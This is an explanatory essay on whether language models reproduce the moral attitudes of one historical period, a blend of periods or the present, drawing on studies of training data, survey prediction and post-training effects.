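# Whether a language model holds one era's values or a blend of many eras

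## What it means for a model to hold the values of a period

A large language model learns to write from a very large collection of human text, including books, newspapers, court rulings and web pages from several centuries. The people who wrote these texts disagreed about right and wrong, partly because they lived at different times. A model trained on them might end up with the attitudes of one period, a blend of attitudes from many periods, or many separate outlooks that appear under different conditions.

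Attitudes to same-sex relations, for example, have changed within living memory. In 2001, 40% of Americans considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable. The share reached 71% in 2022, fell to 64% a year later and stood at 62% in May 2026, according to *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), a report by the polling company Gallup. Americans did not share one view even within a single month. In the 2026 survey, 81% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans called such relations acceptable.

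If someone asks a chatbot whether same-sex relations are acceptable, it might say that they are, or it might take no side and list the positions other people hold. If the user asks what Americans think, the reply might contain a percentage from 2001, 2022 or 2026. If the user asks for a newspaper editorial of 1925, the chatbot might write a condemnation. Because one program could produce all of these, no single reply is enough to show whose values it holds. "Hold" here means a regularity in what the program writes and implies nothing about an inner life.

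### From old text to an answer

Developers build language models in stages. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the token the author wrote becomes more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The procedure rewards accurate prediction of an abolitionist's pamphlet and a slaveholder's letter alike, regardless of the morals they express. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the first half of a Victorian sermon, it will produce something like the second half.

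In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on written principles and on human or machine feedback about its replies, until it answers questions instead of only extending them as a base model would. The assistant's default answer is its reply to a moral question when the prompt (the text that the user supplies) names no period, place or speaker.

The two stages usually draw on different periods. The feedback and the principles come from people alive now, while the pretraining text goes back much further, so either stage could explain a default answer that fits recent norms. A rare exception is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call a "vintage" language model, meaning one that learns only from historical text. Willison (2026), in a note on the release also titled *Introducing talkie*, lists its two versions.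 The base model has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. For the chat version, its makers continued the training on pairs of instructions and responses extracted from reference works of the same period.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared talkie with GPT-5.5, a current OpenAI model. The researchers took twelve moral questions from old opinion surveys, on matters such as contraception, capital punishment and married women's paid work, rewrote each as an unfinished sentence, and had both models complete every sentence 25 times. In 94 of its 300 completions, GPT-5.5 commented on the question without taking a position. When the researchers restricted GPT-5.5 to two possible verdicts, the two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. Talkie completed the sentence on marriage between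 people of different races with "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage."

The contrast is large, but it comes from questions that the researchers chose because they are contested, and GPT-5.5 gave its verdicts under constraint. The two models also differ in size, post-training and the date of their text, and Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that no available model differs from talkie only in its cutoff date. Their paper is inconsistent about which talkie they used, since it describes the model in one place as instruction-tuned (post-trained to follow requests) and in another as not. Looking at texts directly is a better way to find out whether the attitudes in them depend on their date.

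### Moral attitudes in dated text

The broadest evidence comes from *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, in which Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues traced the moral associations of more than 20,000 concepts across 150 years of American English. Their method starts with a large word-association study in which present-day participants saw a word such as "smoking" and wrote down what came to mind. If M of a word's T responses are moral terms ("bad", "wrong", "kind"), its moral relevance is M/T. If P of the moral terms are positive and N are negative, its moral polarity is (P − N)/(2T) + 1/2, so 0.5 means an even balance and lower values mean disapproval. In a hypothetical case where 30 of 100 responses to "smoking" are moral terms, 5 positive and 25 negative, the relevance is 0.3 and the polarity is 0.4.

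Nobody ran such studies in the 1850s, so Ramezani and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the two scores from text alone. Its input is a record of which words appear next to each other in a decade's texts, along with numerical summaries of each word's contexts from an earlier language model called BERT. They trained the network on text from the 2000s, for which human scores exist, then applied it to each earlier decade back to the 1850s in a corpus of about 400 million words. On recent words held out of training, its estimates correlated with the human scores at about 0.67 for both relevance and polarity.

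In the reconstructed histories, words for diseases and for supernatural beings (god, devil, ghost) both have high moral relevance, but over the period it rose for diseases and fell for supernatural beings. "Axis" jumps in the 1940s and again in the 2000s, perhaps because of George W. Bush's phrase "axis of evil". The names of nations and peoples take on slightly more moral weight, and a slightly more negative tone, in decades when they are at war. A word's frequency hardly predicts its moral relevance (the correlation is 0.08), so the changes do not simply reflect how often people wrote about a thing.

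It is harder to know how far to trust the estimates for older decades. The network learned the link between word usage and moral feeling from the 2000s, and if that link was different in 1860, the estimates for 1860 are wrong and no human data exist to show it. The historical checks are indirect, showing that the scores change as historians would expect around wars, epidemics and political leaders. Other methods also find moral change in historical texts. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) inferred shifts in the moral standing of slavery and democracy over centuries from the words used near them in each period's texts. *Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam) tracked the rise and fall of moral vocabulary in English-language books between 1900 and 2007. A model that learns to predict text from all these decades has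 to learn some of the differences between them, because those differences affect which word comes next.

All of this evidence is about writers. A corpus contains only people who got into print and whose work was kept, whereas a pollster can draw a sample of adults. Ramezani and colleagues list editorial policy and genre among the things that shape their data, which cover only American English. Talkie's pretraining text consists of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law, so it includes editors, scientists, patent lawyers and judges but leaves out most other people. Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's answers with the earliest available poll on each question and found agreement on five of the eight questions they could check this way. This is a weak test, because the polls were taken after talkie's text ends. A model that reproduces "the values of 1930"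 therefore reproduces, at best, what writers of the time put on paper.

### Judgement, prediction and imitation

The chatbot replies at the start of this section are of different kinds, and experiments on models elicit the same kinds. A researcher can ask for a judgement that the model gives as its own ("Are same-sex relations morally acceptable?"), a prediction of what some population thinks ("What share of Americans in 2001 called them acceptable?"), or prose in a period's voice ("Write as a newspaper editor of 1925").

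Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. A model that correctly answers 40% for 2001 could hold any view itself, just as a historian can report an opinion without sharing it. Imitation depends on style as well as attitude, and a pastiche can express the opinions of 2020 in the vocabulary of 1925. Style can also distort a measurement. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, includes fill-in-the-blank questions on which models trained mostly on recent text can do worse than chance. The paper attributes this to long answers, in which modern phrasing can look more probable to a model than the authentic wording.

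A model's judgement of what is right can differ from its prediction of what people do, even when no difference of period is involved. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports an experiment that gave six models a scenario in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The researchers varied the severity of the crime and asked whether it is right to report it, whether people report it, and "Do you report it?" The models almost always judged reporting to be right, with median rates above 90%. Their predictions that people would report were much lower and fell as the relationship grew closer. When the culprit was a best friend caught in a serious burglary, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people would not do it, out of loyalty. The models' statements about what they themselves would do followed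 their judgements of what is right, not their predictions of what people do.

The experiment concerns loyalty rather than history, and the models could answer only yes or no, followed by a written reason. It still affects how to read historical experiments. If a model matches surveys from the 1970s when asked to predict them, the researcher learns that it knows something about the 1970s. She would have to ask a different question to learn whether its own judgements date from then.

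*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) treats the first person as a role when a model gives a judgement "as its own", and warns that such answers do not demonstrate a lasting artificial self. It recommends comparing what a model states about its principles with what it does across tasks. A default answer therefore shows only what the model outputs under one kind of prompt, and a small change of wording may alter it.

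### Weighing the eras

A short formula puts the competing views on one scale. Let *e* stand for an era, and suppose that every piece of training text comes from one era or another. Then

P(answer | prompt) = Σₑ P(e | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, e)

The left side is the probability that the model gives a certain answer to a certain prompt. On the right, P(answer | prompt, e) is the probability of that answer if the text comes from era *e*, P(e | prompt) is the probability that the text comes from that era given the wording of the prompt, and Σₑ sums the products over all eras. The model's probability for an answer is therefore an average across eras, weighted by how likely the prompt is to come from each one.

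By Bayes' rule, the weight P(e | prompt) is proportional to P(e) × P(prompt | e), where P(e) is the era's share of the training text and P(prompt | e) is how likely writers of that era were to produce this wording. The three views are claims about how these weights behave.

If a model has an averaged outlook, the weight on each era stays near that era's share of the text whatever the prompt, and the answers mix the periods in fixed proportions. If a model reflects the present, the weight is on recent years. If a model is a context-dependent mixture, the weights on the eras change with the prompt, so the same model shows different outlooks to different users.

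These claims are hard to tell apart. "Same-sex relations" is a modern phrase, so an ideal predictor would respond to it by giving more weight to recent text. Its default answer would then look like present-day opinion, even though the model could still predict text from every other period. A single percentage does not separate the claims either, since a weight of 0.71 on the answers of 2022 and 0.29 on those of 2001 gives 62%, the same as the share for 2026. A dated prompt, which names the year or period whose outlook the user wants, is more informative, but it can also mislead. A sentence that begins "In 1900 most people believed" probably comes from a later historian, so an ideal predictor would continue it with what historians write about 1900, which may differ from what people wrote in 1900.

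The formula describes an ideal predictor, whose probabilities exactly match those of its training text. Real models may depart from it because they have limited capacity and may have seen too little text from some periods to distinguish one decade from the next. Post-training also changes what a model is trained to produce, from the words that some author would have written to the replies that developers and raters prefer. When GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in the test by Yakura and colleagues, its post-training may well have influenced it more than the habits of any era's writers. For an assistant, then, the formula's weights summarise the pattern of its answers and need not correspond to any calculation inside it.

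The formula describes one model at one moment, while the criticism that models hold back moral change is about a succession of models. A model lags if its answers match an earlier date but its successors keep moving forward. Values freeze if they stay the same across successive models while society changes, or if the models keep society from changing. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) calls the lag "temporal bias" and explains that a model's knowledge of social norms stops at the date of its training data, so its output falls behind until developers retrain or fine-tune it.

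A model that lags behind the public is not necessarily more conservative than the public. In 2026, a model whose answers matched those of Americans in 2022 would show 71% acceptance of same-sex relations, nine points more than the public. If its successor in 2030 matched the public of 2026, the models would be lagging. If the successor were still at 71%, whatever the public then thought, the models would be frozen. Testing a single model cannot distinguish these cases, because it shows which year the model matches but not whether later models match a later year.

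## The view that a model averages the periods it was trained on

A language model normally uses the same parameters to predict texts from every period. Training it on a sermon from 1850 can therefore change its predictions for a blog post from 2020, and vice versa. On the averaging view, the result is one fixed blend of outlooks that may match no single period.

Some projects deliberately exclude text written after a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several English models with such cutoffs. They include TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small models with cutoff years between 2011 and 2022, and Ranke-4B, whose versions have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The question of averaging still arises for these models, because their training data mixes text from the decades before the cutoff.

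### Why training could produce an average

The strongest argument for the view comes from what pretraining rewards. Suppose that the same undated words, "Divorce is", occur in texts from several eras. Let wₑ be the share of these occurrences that comes from era *e*, and pₑ(y) the probability that a writer of that era continues with the word *y*. When the author's next word is *y*, training charges the model a penalty of −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability that the model gave to that word. The average penalty is

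L(q) = −Σₑ wₑ Σ_y pₑ(y) log q(y)

and the prediction that makes it as small as possible is

q(y) = Σₑ wₑ pₑ(y)

This is a weighted average of the eras' habits. A model that predicted only what writers of 2020 would say would have a high loss on text from 1950. The average is the previous section's era-weight formula in the special case where the wording does not indicate the period.

That case may be common, because most text does not include the date it was written. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) describe web text as coming from many points in time, generally "without any explicit temporal grounding", and hypothesise that pretraining leaves models with "a chaotic sense of time".

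The proportions may also favour the past more than a model's cutoff date suggests. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) counted how often each year appears in the phrase "In [year]" in the pretraining text of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The text runs to 2023, yet the most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. The counts don't show when the texts were written, since someone writing in 2015 can mention 2008, but they do suggest that people keep writing about a year long after it ends.

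### The implied-year test

If a model averages the periods it was trained on, its answers should reflect the mixture. A natural test is to find its implied year, the survey year whose answers are closest to the model's. An invented example shows what the test can and cannot detect. Suppose that 10% of a model's training text comes from 1950, 30% from 1990 and 60% from 2020, and that public approval on three moral questions changed as follows.

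| Question | 1950 | 1990 | 2020 | Model's average | Implied year | A model truly from 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 80% | 65% | 2005 | 65% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 56% | 2008 | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 80% | 80% | 74% | 1986 | 80% |

On question 1, the average is 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.6 × 80 = 65%. If opinion moved in a straight line from 50% in 1990 to 80% in 2020, it passed 65% in 2005. Judged on this question alone, the model matches 2005 exactly, although its training data contains nothing from that year.

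An average can be distinguished from an earlier date only by comparing several questions whose answers changed at different times. Opinion on question 3 had stopped changing by 1990, but the small share of text from 1950 pulls the average down to 74%, a level last seen in 1986. In no single year was approval 65, 56 and 74% on the three questions. The closest year is 2007, when approval would have been 67, 54 and 80%, which is still six points off on question 3.

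Six points is a small gap when a poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points either way, so a real test needs many questions. Public opinion also reverses, as American acceptance of same-sex relations did after 2022, so the same percentage can match two different years.

The test also needs to record the percentage for each answer. If a researcher records only the more probable answer, the invented model approves on all three questions, exactly as a model of 2020 would. Looking only at the most common answer can hide changes in real surveys too. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same question in the same country in an older and a newer year. Where opinion had shifted, the most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of cases. In Bangladesh, the share of people who thought army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9%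 in 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common answer.

### Facts that change with the year

Researchers first measured a model's implied year with factual questions, where a dated answer is either right or wrong. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, such as "Who is the most recent winner of the Stanley Cup?", each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They scored a model's reply against the correct answer for every year using F1, a measure of word overlap that runs here from 0 to 100, and looked for the year with the highest score.

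Llama 2, a Meta model whose pretraining text ended in September 2022, scored highest against the answers that were correct in 2019. The version with 70 billion parameters scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022, and 55.9 when the researchers compared each reply with whichever year it matched best. Many of its replies were out of date but had once been correct.

The second figure makes the model look better than it is, because a question with many past answers gives it many chances to match one. Scoring by word overlap also gives wrong answers partial credit when they share words with right ones. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) reports false positives from this scoring and keeps only 2,930 of the 9,000 test questions.

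Zhao and colleagues then tried to change the year that Llama 2's answers implied. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further, on a much smaller set of examples) with answers that were correct in 2022, using questions that it could already sometimes answer. The prompts contained no date. The model's score against 2022 answers rose 62%, from 17.2 to 27.9. Telling the untuned model to answer as of 2022, with a few worked examples, raised the score to 27.4. Fine-tuning to 2010 gave 2.8 times the untuned score for that year. As a check, they also fine-tuned a model on answers from random years, and this did not align it to a recent date.

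These results only partly support the averaging view. Without instructions, Llama 2 drew on many years at once, as the view predicts, but a little further training or a line in the prompt changed the proportions considerably. The questions also concern facts, such as which team won the Stanley Cup, and there is no midpoint between two winners. Moral attitudes come in degrees, so a model could in principle hold an attitude between those of two periods.

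Newer base models still give scattered dates. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts to get OLMo 2 base models to state the current year. The 7-billion-parameter model gave 2016 on average and the 1-billion-parameter model gave 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts, although their training text ended in 2023.

The same study found that verb tense gives a much more accurate estimate of when a model's training text ends. A base model predicts "was" after "In 2015 there", but "is" or "will" when the year is far enough ahead. Across 13 base models, the year at which the predicted tense changed was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training text. This is evidence against the view that a model has one blended sense of its date, but it is weaker than it looks because every prompt in the test names a year, and the averaging argument concerns prompts that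 do not.

*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "nostalgia bias" for a model's reliance on older information, and reports from a test on predicting news events that models favour older knowledge. The paper counts everything before a model's release as its past, but training text ends some time earlier, so models may do worse on recent events partly because they never saw text about them.

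### Predicting public opinion

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 apply the implied-year test to attitudes. Both ask a model to predict what percentage of a country's people would choose each answer to a survey question, so they measure how it represents a population's attitudes, not its own judgments.

Saha and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3, against two long-running international surveys. They kept the three quarters of questions on which a model's prediction, with no year in the prompt, came close to the real answers from at least one year. The newest survey was the closest match for these undated predictions in only 46–48% of cases. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four models' undated predictions for 40 countries with successive rounds of the World Values Survey. It placed the countries on a map with two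 dimensions, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression (tolerance, gender equality and political participation). On average over the 36 countries that had clearly moved on the map, every model came closest to the latest round. For individual countries, the latest round was the best match in only 36% of cases with Claude Opus 4.8 and about 57% with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. The years implied by the predictions were on average between 4.5 and 7 years behind the latest survey.

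The invented example suggests that an average would scatter the implied years like this, but random error would too. The models' positions missed the latest survey by 0.15 to 0.24 units on the map, and Daryani and colleagues counted a country as moving if its path covered as little as 0.13 units in a decade. For the slower countries, then, which survey round comes closest is partly luck. Because there is no later round to match, luck can only make the implied year earlier, so even a model centred exactly on the present would show some lag.

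The models' placements on self-expression count against the view that a model purely averages periods. A weighted average cannot lie beyond the most extreme of its parts. Nearly all the countries had moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model that blends in older text should place them behind the latest survey on both dimensions. Three of the four models did place countries slightly too far towards tradition, but Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 placed them ahead of the latest survey on self-expression. This may be because people whose writing reaches the web are more liberal than a representative sample, in which case the models mix kinds of people as well as periods.

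The best behavioural evidence for averaging comes from changing the year in the prompt. If a model blends periods in fixed proportions, its answer should barely change, and it often does barely change. Canadian attitudes to abortion shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama 3.3 predicted similar answers for both years. Saha and colleagues compared pairs of predictions in all the cases where opinion had changed at least moderately. Both predictions were closer to the same year's survey in 80–87% of the pairs, and each was closer to its own year's survey in only 9–15%.

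The pattern weakens where opinion changed most. In those cases, naming the older year improved the predictions of all six models on average, which could not happen if the models held a strictly fixed mixture of eras. Daryani and colleagues also warn that a model may store information about the past that a simple date in the prompt does not bring out.

### Mixed probabilities and compromise views

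The mathematical argument above shows that a model should average *probabilities*, but a model that does so need not hold an average *opinion*.

Take a question answered on a scale from 1 (never justified) to 10 (always justified), and suppose that half of a model's text comes from an era in which everyone answers 2 and half from an era in which everyone answers 9. A model that mixes probabilities answers 2 half the time and 9 half the time. A model with a compromise view answers 5 or 6 every time. Both have a mean of 5.5, and a study that reports only means cannot tell them apart. The spread can. For a mixture with means μₑ and variances σₑ² in the separate eras, and an overall mean μ, the variance is

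Σₑ wₑ σₑ² + Σₑ wₑ (μₑ − μ)²

The second term is the disagreement between eras. In this example it gives a standard deviation of 3.5 points, compared with half a point for the compromise.

Critics of the averaging view can argue that users never see the average. Each reply is a sample that gives one era's answer. The reply also tends to stay with that era, because the model conditions each new sentence on those it has already written.

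The invented example can be used to test whether a model is a mixture of eras or has a single averaged outlook. Suppose that the model answers question 2 and then question 1 in the same conversation, and that within each era people's answers to the two questions are unrelated. If an ideal mixture disapproves on question 2, it has probably drawn on older text, and its chance of approving on question 1 falls from 65% to about 53%. If it approves on question 2, the chance rises to about 75%. A model with a single averaged outlook stays at 65% in both cases. In a test on a real model, the researcher would have to subtract the effect of opinions that go together among people of the same period.

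Supporters of the averaging view have a fair point about scale. Although each person who asks a question receives one era's answer, a million people who ask it receive the mixture, and a study that samples a model many times will measure that mixture. The studies by Saha and by Daryani do not need repeated samples, because they ask for the whole distribution in one reply. A forecast of what a country's people think should be a set of percentages, so an error in the mixture affects every user who asks for one.

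A model could also learn a true compromise view from writers who survey a dispute, since they often end in the middle. Post-training may also teach an assistant to present several positions without choosing one, which can look like a compromise between eras. GPT-5.5 sometimes showed this reticence in the experiment by Yakura and colleagues.

### Clues in the wording, and the effect of post-training

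The averaging argument assumes that a prompt gives no hint of its date, but modern wording such as "same-sex relations" points to recent text. Even a slight clue has a large effect on an ideal predictor. If the wording of question 1 is ten times as common in text from 2020 as in text from the other two years, the weight on 2020 rises from 60% to 94%, the average answer from 65% to 78%, and the implied year from 2005 to about 2018. The predictor would then average the periods only for questions whose wording gives no hint of their date.

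Pollsters keep the wording of survey questions constant from year to year, so the questions give few clues about the period. A model is therefore most likely to show an average on these questions, and the results may overstate how much it averages in everyday use. Defenders of the averaging view can still reply that real models use clues badly. A stated year is a far stronger clue than a turn of phrase, yet in the study by Saha and colleagues it improved the prediction for only 20–44% of items and worsened it for a similar share.

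The weakness extends to facts. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked a chat version of Llama 2 who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020. It named Toshiba, although Sharp owned the company by then and the model's training text ran to 2022.

Post-training poses a different problem for this view because it narrows the spread of a base model's answers. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example requests and replies, the smaller OLMo 2 model answered 2023 to all ten prompts, and the probability it gave to its answer rose from about 6% to 60%. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning without any example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which removed every year. The spread still vanished, but the model settled on 2021. When they moved all the years in the examples forward by 200, it settled on 2223. Practice in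 following instructions was enough to produce a single answer, and the dates in the examples determined which one. If moral answers behave the same way, an assistant no longer draws on a mixture of eras when it gives its own view, and the case for averaging applies mainly to base models.

The narrowing may not go very deep. Fine-tuning with shifted years changed the year that the model stated, but the year implied by its verb tenses returned to about 2020 unless the target was fairly near. A model fine-tuned to take its target year from the system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) stated the right year for 94.6% of 351 targets but used the right tense for 1.7%. These experiments did not test moral attitudes, but if they divide in the same way, an assistant could give up-to-date verdicts while its less explicit judgements, such as which details of a story it treats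 as shameful, still followed the pretraining mixture.

Fine-tuning may also add to the mixture of eras. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a series of models with different cutoff dates that all received the same fine-tuning on text from before 1999. On average, the model whose pretraining matched the date of the test material still did better than the others, but its advantage was smaller than in an earlier study. The paper's hypothesis is that examples from one fixed period diluted what each model had learned about its own period.

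## The view that a model speaks for the present

The second view is that a model's default answers follow the norms of the years shortly before its training ended. On moral questions that divided people a century ago, current chatbots tend to give answers that suit the 2020s. GPT-5.5, for example, disagreed with talkie on most of the questions Yakura and colleagues put to both. Supporters of this view can point to three causes. Pretraining data contains far more recent text than old text, later writers judge the old attitudes they quote, and post-training adds the judgements of people alive now.

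### The weight of recent text

Most pretraining text comes from web pages, which developers usually get from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the Common Crawl archive holds over 300 billion pages, but the oldest copies date only from 2008. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a recent open model family, describes a model whose pretraining text comes mostly from 104 Common Crawl snapshots taken between mid-2013 and late 2024. The snapshots contained 252.6 billion documents, and the developers kept 38.7 billion after filtering.

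Old books add very little text to a training collection drawn from the web. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text that includes more than 130,000 books from the Library of Congress and the holdings of Project Gutenberg, an online library of over 75,000 books. At a generous 100,000 tokens each, these books total about 20 billion tokens. FineWeb, a filtered web collection described in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), has 15 trillion, more than 700 times as many. The Common Pile also includes 42 million items from the Biodiversity Heritage Library, but these are about plants and animals and contain little about subjects such as marriage or divorce.

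However, a snapshot's date is when its pages were copied, and a page copied in 2024 may contain a blog post from 2009 or a novel from 1890. Most of the large collections examined in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) record when a document entered the collection instead of when it was written. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found a publication date in the code of only 10–15% of the web pages it sampled. Removing duplicates can make text look even newer. *RedPajama* (2024) explains that duplicates in RedPajama-V2 were removed by working back from the newest snapshot to the oldest, so a page that stayed online for ten years would count only under its latest date.

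Other evidence still points to the recent past. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) took a million web addresses from a collection of captioned images and looked them up in the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages. The archive had dates for 22.7% of the addresses and had first saved the great majority of those within the previous ten years. Images may differ in age from running text, and the undated addresses may be older or newer than the dated ones.

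An undated question about interracial marriage will therefore probably draw an answer from the web era, because text from 1930 has so little weight. The answer need not reflect one recent year, though. American attitudes to same-sex relations changed greatly during the web era, so writing from that era includes plenty from both before and after the change.

Some of the newest text comes from other models. In a sample of English pages from July 2026, Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in 10% of all pages and in over a third of those published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports a sharp recent rise in probable AI text in three widely used pretraining collections. Such text gives recent years more weight in the training data, but the opinions in it may be those of an earlier assistant, with that assistant's date and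 slant.

### Old attitudes with later verdicts

An opinion from 1925 can enter a training collection in a newspaper of 1925 or in a later text that quotes the newspaper. The later writer usually has a view of the opinion. A history textbook that quotes an editorial against interracial marriage will probably go on to describe the laws that such opinions supported and the campaign to repeal them. Suppose the editorial appears once in a newspaper archive and is quoted forty times in later books and web pages. In forty of those forty-one places, a later writer wrote the words that follow it. A model that learns to predict those words learns the attitude together with its criticism.

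The era-weight formula assigns all forty of these texts to recent eras, so writing about the past can increase the weight of the present. Zhu and colleagues found a sign of how much such writing there is when they had GPT-4o classify about 500 items from recent Wikipedia text and BBC news. It labelled 97.83% of the Wikipedia items as historical in content and 91.86% of the BBC items as recent. One of their examples is an article called "History of India" dated January 2017.

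The classification covered only what the texts were about, and Wikipedia's rules ask editors to keep their own opinions out. It therefore shows that people today write a great deal about the past, but not how often they judge it. An experiment by Yakura and colleagues offers some indirect support. Its 240 participants interacted with either a historically bounded model or a contemporary one. Those who used the historical model showed less of the "illusion of moral decline", the tendency to think that people used to be more moral, than those who used the contemporary model. A current model that describes the past from a later point of view could produce this difference, but so could a difference in style or post-training.

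Later writers also choose which old views to quote. They often return to arguments over slavery or votes for women, but seldom refute an old rule about how long a widow should wear black. Attitudes that faded without dispute may therefore reach the model mainly through old texts, without later criticism. On those subjects, the only argument that the model holds present-day norms is that old text makes up a small share of its training data.

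The same tendency makes it harder to get a model to express the outlook of a past period. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that leading models did not write convincingly as people of an earlier time when told to.

### Raters and written principles

Post-training brings in judgements that developers collected on purpose. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, describe where these came from for an assistant built by the AI company Anthropic. Most of the human feedback on helpfulness came from North Americans, whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Training for honesty and harmlessness used a short list of written principles, some of which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted by the United Nations in 1948. A list written in the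 2020s can therefore carry the language of an earlier period.

Durmus and colleagues asked this assistant multiple-choice questions from international surveys, including whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The assistant gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, while about 31% of Americans chose it. Much of this gap may be due to caution, rather than a very recent attitude or one ahead of the American public, because the assistant gave 67.3% to "depends on the situation" and declined in a written reply to make moral judgements at all. That caution comes from post-training, but it doesn't clearly belong to any era.

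### The same questions before and after post-training

Researchers can find out what post-training contributes by asking base and post-trained models the same opinion questions. In an early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared each model's distribution of answers with those of the US public and of 60 demographic groups.

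The score is 1 minus the ratio of the distance between two response distributions to the largest possible distance. The distance measures how far probability must move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. If a whole group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model always chooses the next option, "a fair amount", the probability moves one step out of a possible three, and the score is 0.67. The following are the scores by political ideology for two OpenAI models.

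| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base model's answers were closest to those of moderates and about equally far from those of liberals and conservatives. The post-trained model's answers were closest to those of liberals, but further than the base model's from every group in the table, partly because it put nearly all its probability on one answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its lean varied by subject, though, and it expressed conservative views on religion.

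Santurkar and colleagues had to rely on the companies' descriptions to decide which models were base models. More recent studies use open models, so researchers can be sure that the base and instruction-tuned versions share the same pretraining. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared matched pairs on questionnaires about values and personality. Scores for benevolence, universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone) and agreeableness rose after instruction tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average on the questionnaires' rating scales. This is weak evidence that tuning gives a model the values of a later era, because a kind person in Victorian times would also have scored well on benevolence.

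In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined when a model's positions change during post-training. They followed four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, testing saved copies during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers early, and the direction of the change depended on the training examples. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and replies, the same model's probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

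The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the one that raters preferred. Bhatia and colleagues report little further change at this stage, and explain that the preferred and rejected replies in a standard dataset express nearly the same values. However, one of the three methods they tried raised supportive answers on climate change by 0.27. Their main result may explain why Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions their assistant matched. If fine-tuning on examples has already set a model's positions, more feedback may change them very little.

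These findings complicate the idea that post-training adds the judgements of living people. WildChat's replies came from GPT-3.5 and Alpaca's from another model, so a new assistant learns in part to answer like an older one, whose manner of answering was shaped by living people a few years earlier.

A model may also keep its knowledge of public opinion while its own answers move away from it. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave three matched pairs of base and post-trained models 59 questions about economics that Pew had asked in 2019. In one task, the model answered repeatedly as an individual respondent, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, it directly estimated the percentage for each option. They measured error as distance along the answer scale. Spreading probability evenly over the options gives an error of 0.58. As respondents, the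 base models had errors of 0.42 to 0.46 and the post-trained models had errors of 0.57 to 0.70. As estimators, two of the three post-trained models did clearly better than their base versions (0.42 against 0.49, and 0.35 against 0.46), and the third pair was level.

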